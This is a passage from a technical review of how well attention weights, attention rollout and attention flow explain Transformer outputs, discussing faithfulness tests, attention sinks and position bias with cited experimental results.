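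The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The translation test measures consistency, and a method could be perfectly consistent without describing the model at all, for example by always ranking nouns first. Perturbation methods may also have done poorly on the test because their scores are signed, meaning they can be positive or negative. All but one of the methods with signed scores had correlations below 0.25, while all the methods that give only positive scores were above 0.56. One gradient-based method went from 0.06 to 0.72 when it used unsigned magnitudes instead of signed averages.

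Whether the advantage is unfair is also debatable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, which an ablation method measures directly. The more practical worry is that a method and a test may share artefacts, for example when both use zero vectors. Using one kind of removal to compute the scores and another to test them would help to separate influence from these artefacts.

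### Soft perturbation

Zhao and Aletras propose a gentler form of ablation. Instead of removing whole tokens, they randomly set some entries of each token's input vector to zero, in proportion to the token's attribution score. For a token with vector $x_i$ and score $a_i$ between 0 and 1,

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

where $e_i$ is a list of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $q$ is the probability of keeping an entry. Soft comprehensiveness uses $q = 1 - a_i$ and soft sufficiency uses $q = a_i$. With vectors of 768 entries and a score of 0.7, soft comprehensiveness zeroes about 538 entries and soft sufficiency about 230. This removes the need to choose $k$, and it takes account of differences between scores that a simple top-$k$ list ignores.

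Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency by measuring how often each one gave a better result for a real attribution method's scores than for random scores. They tested five methods on four English classification tasks. The real method did better 52.9% of the time under soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% under the hard version. The figures for sufficiency were 46.2% (soft) and 34.9% (hard).

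That is an improvement, but random guessing would get 50%. Ties appear to count as failures, which may lower the figures somewhat. The comparison also assumes that the real methods were more faithful than random scores, so a low figure could be due to a bad measure or a bad method. Results also varied a lot by task. Soft sufficiency rated the real method above random scores 56.0% of the time on medical abstracts but only 29.4% on news articles, where the hard version did better.

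Layer-averaged attention scores add up to 1 over the whole input, so the average score in a 300-token text is about 0.003. Without rescaling, soft comprehensiveness would zero only two or three of a typical token's 768 embedding entries and hardly change the model's output.

### Why disagreement does not show which method is wrong

Researchers also judge a method by comparing it with others. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and single-token ablation, and treated the weak correlations as evidence against attention. Several later papers presented closer agreement with established methods as a sign of improvement.

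Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether the established methods agree with each other. They applied five of them, including Integrated Gradients and the surrogate-model method LIME, to a recurrent network and to DistilBERT, a small Transformer, using 500 examples from each of five datasets. The average $\tau$ was 0.27 between the five methods, excluding pairs of close variants, and 0.17 between these methods and attention-based scores. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.27 means that two methods put about 63% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

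The five methods agreed much less with one another on the Transformer, DistilBERT (average $\tau$ of 0.11), than on the recurrent network (0.43). On DistilBERT, they agreed slightly better with attention rollout (0.17) than with one another. Rejecting attention for low agreement would therefore mean rejecting the five methods too.

Neely and colleagues conclude instead that correlation only shows whether two rankings are similar. Without a known correct ranking, it can't show whether either one is wrong. Several rankings may also be equally faithful, because each captures only part of what the model did.

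Two methods can agree on all the tokens that matter and still have a low correlation. In a review of 100 tokens, for example, only five might affect the output, and both methods might rank those five at the top in the same order. The other 95 tokens form 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs, so if the methods order them at random, the expected $\tau$ is only about 0.10. That is close to the figure for DistilBERT, although Neely and colleagues did not test whether their methods agreed on the top tokens.

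High agreement also proves little, because related methods can share the same errors. On the recurrent network, Integrated Gradients and a variant built on it had a $\tau$ of 0.97 on one set of film reviews, mainly because their calculations are similar. When layer-averaged attention and a gradient method disagree about a token, researchers can find out which is right by removing the token, preferably in more than one way.

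## Why can a token get much attention and matter little?

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain a model's output and reached different conclusions. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. A single attention layer on top gave each word position a weight, and the model predicted from the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Most of these models therefore had only one row of attention weights per text, with no layers to average over.

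### Jain and Wallace: different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace published first, in February 2019. They trained models to classify texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, answer questions, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention weights explain an output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the output.

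The table shows how well attention agreed with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, measured by average Kendall's $\tau$ for four of their datasets.

| Dataset | Recurrent model: gradients | Recurrent model: leaving out words | Model without context: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (predicted negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts (predicted baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
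| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Short stories, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. In that model, attention agreed with gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the weak agreement, because the vector it produces at "waste" may contain information from any word in the review.

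Gradients and leaving out words agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This seemed to count against attention at the time, but it seems weaker evidence since Neely and colleagues found that established methods hardly agree with one another on a Transformer.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held a large share of the attention, as in the review with the word "waste", where it was 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many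 texts, the divergence was close to the maximum.

The main exception was discharge summaries that the model had classified as diabetic. A few telltale words probably decided these cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. In the other texts, the recurrent network may have spread much the same information about the class across the vectors at many positions. Averaging near-identical vectors gives about the same result whatever the weights.

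### Serrano and Smith: does removing attended items change the decision?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (June 2019), Serrano and Smith tested whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer. This is a less demanding test than whether it identifies the important words of the input. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final classification step again. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible classes.

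In one set of models, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences. On the topic dataset, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in 9.2% of texts, while removing a random sentence changed it in 1.8%. The weights were therefore informative, but across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy partly explains this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

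They then removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking items by attention did better than a random order but worse than ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to their attention weights. In every model with an encoder (the part of the network that adds context to each word before the attention layer), texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

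The gradients had an advantage because they are signed. Sorting them in descending order puts the items that support the decision first. Attention may rank an item first that counts against the decision, and removing that item strengthens the decision.

Decisions also changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours than when a recurrent network ran over the whole text. Without any encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their model without context. Attention weights are a better guide to the words when the vectors still represent those words.

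### Wiegreffe and Pinter: could a real model have used those weights?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply published in August 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their experiments with alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce them. A trained model's attention weights are constrained because the model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their alternatives might be unlikely under the attention layer itself.

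Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to a single number. Many sets of attention weights are bound to give the same number, so the weights the model used can still be meaningful even if others would give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the model. This barely lowered F1, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1, on two news datasets. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because experiments on a task that doesn't require attention provide little evidence about whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

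In the second test, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without any deliberate attempt to change them. The weights hardly varied on short film-review sentences but varied a lot on summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less surprising.

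In the third test, a simple network scored each word without its context and had to combine the scores using the attention weights it was given. The table shows the resulting F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
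| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's attention weights were more useful than those the simple network learned for itself, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because they can pick out words that are generally useful for judging sentiment even if the recurrent model used other words to reach a particular decision.

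The fourth test used the adversarial model in the last row. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions on all texts with attention weights as different as possible from the first's. This answers their own objection because a real model produces the alternative weights. On long film reviews, the weights reached a divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, while the output probabilities changed by only 0.022 on average and F1 stayed at 0.905. Outside the anaemia task, however, these weights were poor guides for the simple network.

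The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter considered the original experiments exaggerated, but they confirmed that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, at least in some classification tasks. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in attention weights.

Later work found limits to the adversarial result. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that such alternative weights are harder to find if the recurrent model also learns to predict masked words, which ties each vector more closely to its own word. *Explainable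 Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still cites the idea that attention offers one explanation among several to defend a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It also checks the explanations by removing the most-attended sentences.

### What carries over to Transformers

Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads, or with self-attention, could behave differently. There is good reason to expect this. In the 2019 models, the attention weights were the last step before the classifier, so an experimenter could change them without changing the token vectors. In a Transformer, this is possible only in the last layer, because changing the weights in an earlier layer changes the vectors that later layers receive. A finding such as "shuffling the weights changes the output by 0.006" therefore has no direct counterpart for an average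 over 144 heads.

An output computed from weighted vectors depends on the vectors as well as the weights. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show an example with a one-layer Transformer that counts how often each letter occurs in a sequence. Training can lead to two very different solutions. In the expected one, positions give more weight to other positions with the same letter. In the other, every position gives about 40% of its attention to itself and about 7% to each other position, whatever the letters are. A reader could not tell from this second pattern which letters mattered for a count, so that information must come from the value vectors and the rest of the network.

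### Weight times vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a method. They rewrote the output of a head as a sum with one term per token:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Position $j$ therefore contributes $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, and Kobayashi and colleagues measure this contribution by its length, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. For example, a token with an attention weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 makes a contribution of length 0.08. Another token with a weight of only 0.1 but a transformed vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, two and a half times as much.

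This matters because the vectors differ in length. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the smaller BERT and found that the length typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average within a head. In one head of layer 2, the length ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Vector lengths also varied systematically with attention weights. For the separator token, which marks the end of each text segment, weights and lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and largely cancel out. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Special tokens and punctuation received the most attention weight in many layers, but their contributions, measured by length, were generally small.

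Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention to match words in German sentences with words in their English translations. In the best layer, attention weights gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, and using the length of the contributions instead lowered it to 25.0%. A standard alignment program scored 28.4%. These results are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because people made the reference alignments.

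The translation experiment also shows a problem with averaging attention across layers. When the model had just read "a" and was about to write "student", heads in the earlier layers focused on "ein", the German for "a", while heads in the later layers focused on "Schüler", the German for "student". An average over layers would combine attention related to the word just read with attention related to the next word, and only the latter concerns the output.

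Vector length is also an imperfect measure of how much a token matters. If one token adds a long vector and another adds its exact opposite, the two cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. And the measure covers only one attention step, so including the residual connection and the rest of the layer requires further methods.

### Attention sinks in BERT

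The separator token is an attention sink. *What Does BERT Look At?* found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. A passage of 128 tokens contains two separators, which together would get less than 2% of the attention if it were spread evenly.

Attending to the separator seems to be a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, the direct object of a sentence attends to its verb, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Another possible explanation is that the separator gathers information about its whole segment for other positions to use. This is less likely, because heads updating the separator's own vector gave more than 90% of their attention to the two separators, so they gathered almost nothing from the words.

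Gradients support this reading. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing that attention hardly affects BERT's output. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors are short, which explains why it adds very little even when a head gives it much attention.

### The first token in language models

In causal decoders, the sink is usually the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink". The researchers found that in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens and all later layers attend heavily to the first token. They attribute this to the softmax function, which makes every row of attention weights sum to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, the weight must still go somewhere, and the first token can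 receive it because every later position can attend to that token.

To test whether the content of the first tokens matters, Xiao and colleagues ran a larger Llama 2 model on a book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Perplexity (lower is better) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60.

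An attention sink can be indispensable even though its content is almost irrelevant. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token. Removing that token makes the other weights ten times as large on average, because they must now sum to 1, and a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a lot. An ablation test would therefore rate the first token as highly influential. Removing the token does have a large effect, but that doesn't mean the model had taken any information from it.

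### Why models learn sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested the softmax explanation by training models with an attention function whose weights do not have to sum to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The study describes a sink as a store for surplus attention that may add nothing to the values a head computes.

This explains where an idle head puts its attention, but not why so many heads are idle. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose that idle heads keep the model from mixing its vectors too much. Each attention step mixes vectors from different positions, and over many layers and long texts, the vectors could become too similar for the model to tell apart.

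If so, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found both. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the start token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

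They also changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start token. This evidence is weaker, because removing the start token disrupts a model that has always seen one. In a small model trained with a fixed start token, removing it raised the loss (the average prediction error) from 2.69 to 7.56.

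One Gemma head shows the on-off behaviour. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token had the shortest. The head therefore makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise.

Researchers are still studying the cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to a single circuit. It cites an argument that softmax Transformers provably need sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger, as the apostrophe head does. It also cites work on a gated form of attention that avoids sinks.

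### What sinks do to the average

In the earlier example with "key to cabinets", the start token took so much attention in layer 3 that layer 1 had three times as much influence as layer 3 on the order of the words. In general, if sinks receive a share $\sigma_l$ of the attention in layer $l$, that layer influences the order of the ordinary tokens in proportion to $1 - \sigma_l$. In a 32-layer model where sinks receive 10% of the attention in the first two layers and 90% in the other 30, the first two layers contribute 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 units of attention to ordinary tokens, and the other 30 contribute 30 × 0.1 = 3. The first two layers therefore supply 37.5% of the attention that decides the ranking. If they attend mostly to recent tokens, as in Llama 2, the average will favour words near the end of the prompt.

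Rescaling every layer or head after removing the sinks solves this problem but can create another. Suppose an idle head gives 0.98 to the start token, 0.015 to "the" and 0.005 to "key", while an active head gives them 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. In the plain average, "key" leads "the" by 0.353 to 0.108. If each head is first rescaled without the start token, the idle head's small remaining weights count as much as the active head's larger ones, and "key" leads by only 0.51 to 0.49. The plain average keeps the influence of idle heads small. Rescaling makes more sense for whole layers than for single heads, but a layer in which nearly all heads are idle may still not deserve equal weight.

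### Is it enough to exclude the sinks?

Many studies of BERT leave out the special tokens, as *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes. This removes the most obvious errors from a ranking, but not all of them.

Some sinks are not special tokens. In BERT's last layers, full stops and commas replace the separator as sinks. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined the classification token's row in the last layer, which a classifier would use, after training BERT for specific tasks. The separator received the most attention in most tasks, and punctuation did in three others. In language models, removing the start token may leave other sinks. For the smaller Llama 2, keeping only the first token in memory gave a perplexity of 11.88, while keeping the first four gave 9.59, so the model was using several initial tokens as sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained without a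 fixed start token uses whatever token comes first as a sink, which may be an ordinary word in the prompt.

Even with every sink removed, the remaining attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors. With special tokens, full stops and commas excluded, the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.69, compared with 0.28 for its attention weight. Words such as "the" therefore contribute less mainly because their vectors are shorter, and a ranking by attention weight will tend to put them too high.

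### No sign and no target

Attention weights also lack a direction. To see why, take a model with one attention layer whose output is a linear function of the weighted average, as in the analysis by Lopardo and colleagues. The score of a possible output $c$ is then

$$f_c = \sum_j a_j \,(w_c \cdot v_j)$$

where $w_c$ is the learned vector for that output. The factor $w_c \cdot v_j$ can be positive or negative, and it is different for every output. The attention weight $a_j$ is never negative and is the same for all outputs.

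Suppose a language model has read "The key to the cabinets" and is choosing between "is" and "are". The numbers in the table are invented.

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution to "is" | Contribution to "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0.30 | 0.30 × 2 = +0.60 | 0.30 × (−1) = −0.30 |
| cabinets | 0.50 | 0.50 × (−1) = −0.50 | 0.50 × 1.5 = +0.75 |

Attention ranks "cabinets" first whichever verb one wants to explain. If the model writes "is", the top-ranked token made that output less likely. If the model picks its next word at random according to the probabilities, as chat models often do, it could also write "is" on one run and "are" on the next with the same attention weights.

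Averaging over more layers does not add the missing sign, and multiplying each weight by the length of its vector does not either, because lengths are never negative.

Gradients and surrogate models do take the output into account. For the one-layer model, Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient of the output with respect to a token's input vector $e_t$:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = a_t W_v^\top w^\top + \frac{a_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; w\,(v_t - \bar{v})\; W_k^\top q$$

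Here $w$ is the output vector written as a row, $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query, $d$ is the number of entries in $q$, and $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of all the value vectors. The first term describes how the output responds when the token's value changes. The second describes how it responds when the token's key changes and the token gains or loses attention, which matters only if the token's value differs from the average in a way that affects the output. Both terms contain $w$, so the gradient depends on which output is chosen.

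Lopardo and colleagues also found an approximation for the surrogate-model method LIME. In long texts, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to

$$w \cdot (a_t v_t - a_t' v_t')$$

where $a_t'$ and $v_t'$ are the attention weight and value vector of the placeholder that replaces the word. This score has a sign and a target, and it compares the word with what would stand in its place.

The attention weight is a factor in both terms of the gradient, so in this simple model a token with zero weight has zero gradient. Very low attention is therefore a better guide to a token's importance than high attention, since it shows that small changes to the token would have little or no effect. In a deeper Transformer even this inference can fail, because a token that gets no attention from the query position may still affect the output through other positions.

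Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object that attention shows where a model attends but not what affects its output. Their method combines attention and vector lengths with two measures of how the prediction responds to a token, so its scores also depend on the prediction. But the scores are never negative, so for the verb after "cabinets" they could show that a noun mattered but not whether it favoured "is" or "are".

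## Does tracing attention through the layers beat averaging it?

Layer-averaged attention misses tokens that reach the output indirectly, through another position. Two methods from 2020, attention rollout and attention flow, include these tokens by tracing attention from the output back to the input. It is much less clear that they rank tokens better than averaging does, since their original tests compared them with single layers, not with an average. In causal decoders, standard rollout also gives most of the score to the first few tokens, regardless of the text.

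### How much do tokens mix?

After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in the smaller BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They calculated how sensitive the vector at every position after every layer was to small changes in each input token, then converted these gradients into shares that add up to 1. They used 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each.

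A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. It always had the largest share in the first three layers, but some other token had a larger share at 18% of positions after layer 6 and at 30% in the last two layers.

In the upper half of BERT, attention to a position is attention to a vector in which the original token typically has a share below 15%. Brunner and colleagues criticize methods that add up the attention to a position over several layers, as layer averaging does, because the position may hold a different mixture of tokens in each layer.

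The mixing is less severe than it may appear from these figures. An even share among 58 tokens would be 1.7%, and 10.7% is about six times that. Much of the rest came from close neighbours, which supports ranking phrases or sentences instead of single tokens. The shares are also not literally amounts of information, because gradients measure sensitivity to small changes.

Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, and could then pick the right token out of the text 93% of the time. But recognizing a token this way doesn't measure its influence, because the vector at "cabinets" may still be recognizable as "cabinets" even if the part that later layers use is about "key".

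### A two-layer example

A small example has three tokens, a, b and c, and two layers with one head each. In layer 1, b attends only to a, while a and c each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, c attends only to b, while a and b each attend only to themselves. The query position is c.

Information from a reaches b in layer 1 and c in layer 2. The three methods give these scores:

| Method | a | b | c |
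|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-averaged attention | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Attention flow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average assigns no score to position a because position c never attends to it. But removing the token at a could change the output, since it would change the vector that c receives from b.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced both tracing methods. Each starts by averaging the attention weights over the heads of a layer, which gives one matrix $W^{(l)}$ per layer. The next step accounts for the residual connection:

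$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula treats each new vector as half from attention and half from the position's previous vector.

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers. The score of token $j$ for query position $i$ is

$$r_j = \left(A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}\right)_{ij}$$

The matrix product adds up all paths from the query position down to token $j$, with each path weighted by the product of the weights along it. In the example, four paths lead down from c, and each has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

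- c keeps its own content in both layers, so the path ends at c.
- c keeps its own content in layer 2 and attends to itself in layer 1, so the path also ends at c.
- c attends to b in layer 2, and b keeps its own content in layer 1, so the path ends at b.
- c attends to b in layer 2, and b attends to a in layer 1, so the path ends at a.

Layer-averaged attention corresponds to the two middle paths, which each contain exactly one attention step. In deeper models, the average is also the one-step part of rollout if attention has an equal share in every layer.

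How much the average leaves out therefore depends on how much attention contributes compared with the residual connection. In a 12-layer model with the standard equal split between the two, paths with exactly one attention step account for only 0.3% of the total score, and paths with two or more account for nearly all the rest. If attention contributed only 5% in each layer, one-step paths would account for 34% and longer ones for 12%. The remaining 54% would stay at the query position, and the average would be a fairly good substitute for rollout.

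Rollout needs more data than averaging because it also uses the attention rows of every position the paths pass through. A program can process these rows one layer at a time.

Researchers still use and adapt rollout. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) applies rollout to models that process video and text. It weights each head based on how strongly the head attends to the visual tokens, to reduce the effect of noisy heads.

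### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same matrices as a network of pipes. Every position in every layer is a junction, and the weight $A^{(l)}_{km}$ is the capacity of the pipe from position $k$ down to position $m$. The score of token $j$ is the largest amount that can flow from the query position at the top to token $j$ at the bottom:

$$F_j = \max_f \sum_k f^{(L)}_{ik} \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le f^{(l)}_{km} \le A^{(l)}_{km}$$

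At every junction in between, as much must flow out as flows in, and all of the flow must end at $j$.

A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow uses the smallest weight on the path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights. In the example, both pipes on the path from c through b to a have a capacity of 0.5, so a's score is 0.5 under flow and 0.25 under rollout. Adding up the capacities of several paths can overstate the total flow, because the paths may share a pipe.

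Flow scores each token separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. They also tend to be similar for all the tokens that receive much attention, so flow can identify a group of important tokens but is less suited to ranking them. In the example, it gives all three tokens the same score.

The main drawback of tracing attention is the amount of computation it takes. For $n$ tokens and $d$ layers, Abnar and Zuidema give an amount proportional to $d n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

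In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds per prediction to calculate flow in GPT-2 for a seven-word prompt and its continuation. If computing time grew at the stated rate, a text ten times as long would take several hours. To make the network smaller, they suggest grouping tokens or merging layers, for example by averaging the attention weights across layers.

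### What the original experiments compared

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small Transformer, with six layers and eight attention heads per layer, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between these changes and the scores at the classification token.

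| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in that layer only | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention. But raw attention does best in the first layer, where it scores 0.69, only 0.02 below the best tracing result.

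Abnar and Zuidema did not test an average over the layers, but they reported that the raw weights were almost uniform above layer 3 in the examples they examined. Uniform weights add about the same amount to every token, so the first layers would probably determine most of the ranking in an average. The average might therefore have come close to the first layer's 0.69, but only a direct comparison, like those later researchers made on Llama models, could establish this.

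In the first column, which covers layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only in the residual term, which halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the classification token's own score. The order of all the other tokens stays the same, yet the correlation falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout. If Abnar and Zuidema applied their formula as written, the whole drop comes from the rank of the classification token, which most people would leave out of a ranking anyway.

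Tracing had a smaller advantage when the reference was gradients instead of ablation. The final-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On a DistilBERT model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, all three methods did badly, with correlations of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The DistilBERT test used only 100 examples, and the correlations varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the differences are too small to establish much.

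Their example of a sentence that the verb-number model got wrong is more persuasive. Both rollout and flow gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject of the missing verb. Making that noun singular changed the model's prediction, so the tracing methods had picked out a word that affected the output, even though a reader would not have expected it to. They also picked out the correct subject in other sentences, but any method that favours nouns would do the same.

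Both tracing methods also take the attention weights at face value, although very different weights can produce the same output in Transformers too. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has clearly more tokens than a value vector has entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights generally produce the same output.

They therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, this removes the peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers. Abnar and Zuidema suggested using effective attention in their methods instead of the raw weights. But some effective weights can be negative, so they could not be used directly as capacities in a flow network.

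### Why rollout favours early tokens in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema ran their tests on encoders. They warned that in causal decoders both methods would be biased towards the first tokens and would need to be corrected for how many positions each position can attend to.

Even perfectly uniform attention produces this bias. Suppose a causal decoder reads three tokens and every position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. The first position gives itself a weight of 1, the second gives 1/2 to each of the first two, and the third gives 1/3 to each of the three. After two layers without residual connections, the first token's share of the last position's score is

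$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.61$$

The last position attends equally to all three tokens, but the other two positions also pass on content from the first token. The next table extends the calculation to more layers and different residual shares.

| Method | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-averaged attention, any number of layers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
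| Matrix product without residual connections, 2 layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Standard rollout, 2 layers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Standard rollout, 12 layers | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rollout with 5% attention in each layer, 12 layers | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The residual connection delays the bias but does not prevent it. With 12 layers, standard rollout gives the first token 94% of the score. Leaving the first token out of the ranking would not remove the bias, because the second token still scores about six times as high as the third. The average does not have this bias because it uses only the last position's own weights, but it still gives high scores to attention sinks.

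Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, for causal Transformers without residual connections whose learned matrices stay within certain bounds. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the product approaches 1 for every position, regardless of the text. This happens because softmax never makes a permitted attention weight exactly zero, so every layer passes a little more of the score to earlier positions. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but doesn't change the limit.

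Real models do not behave this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how much tokens at different positions affect the next-token prediction. On average, influence was often high at the beginning and end of a text and lower in the middle. They then tested whether rollout could reproduce this pattern with a better estimate of the residual connection. Instead of giving attention a fixed share of one half, they calculated its share in each layer $l$ from the lengths of the vectors:

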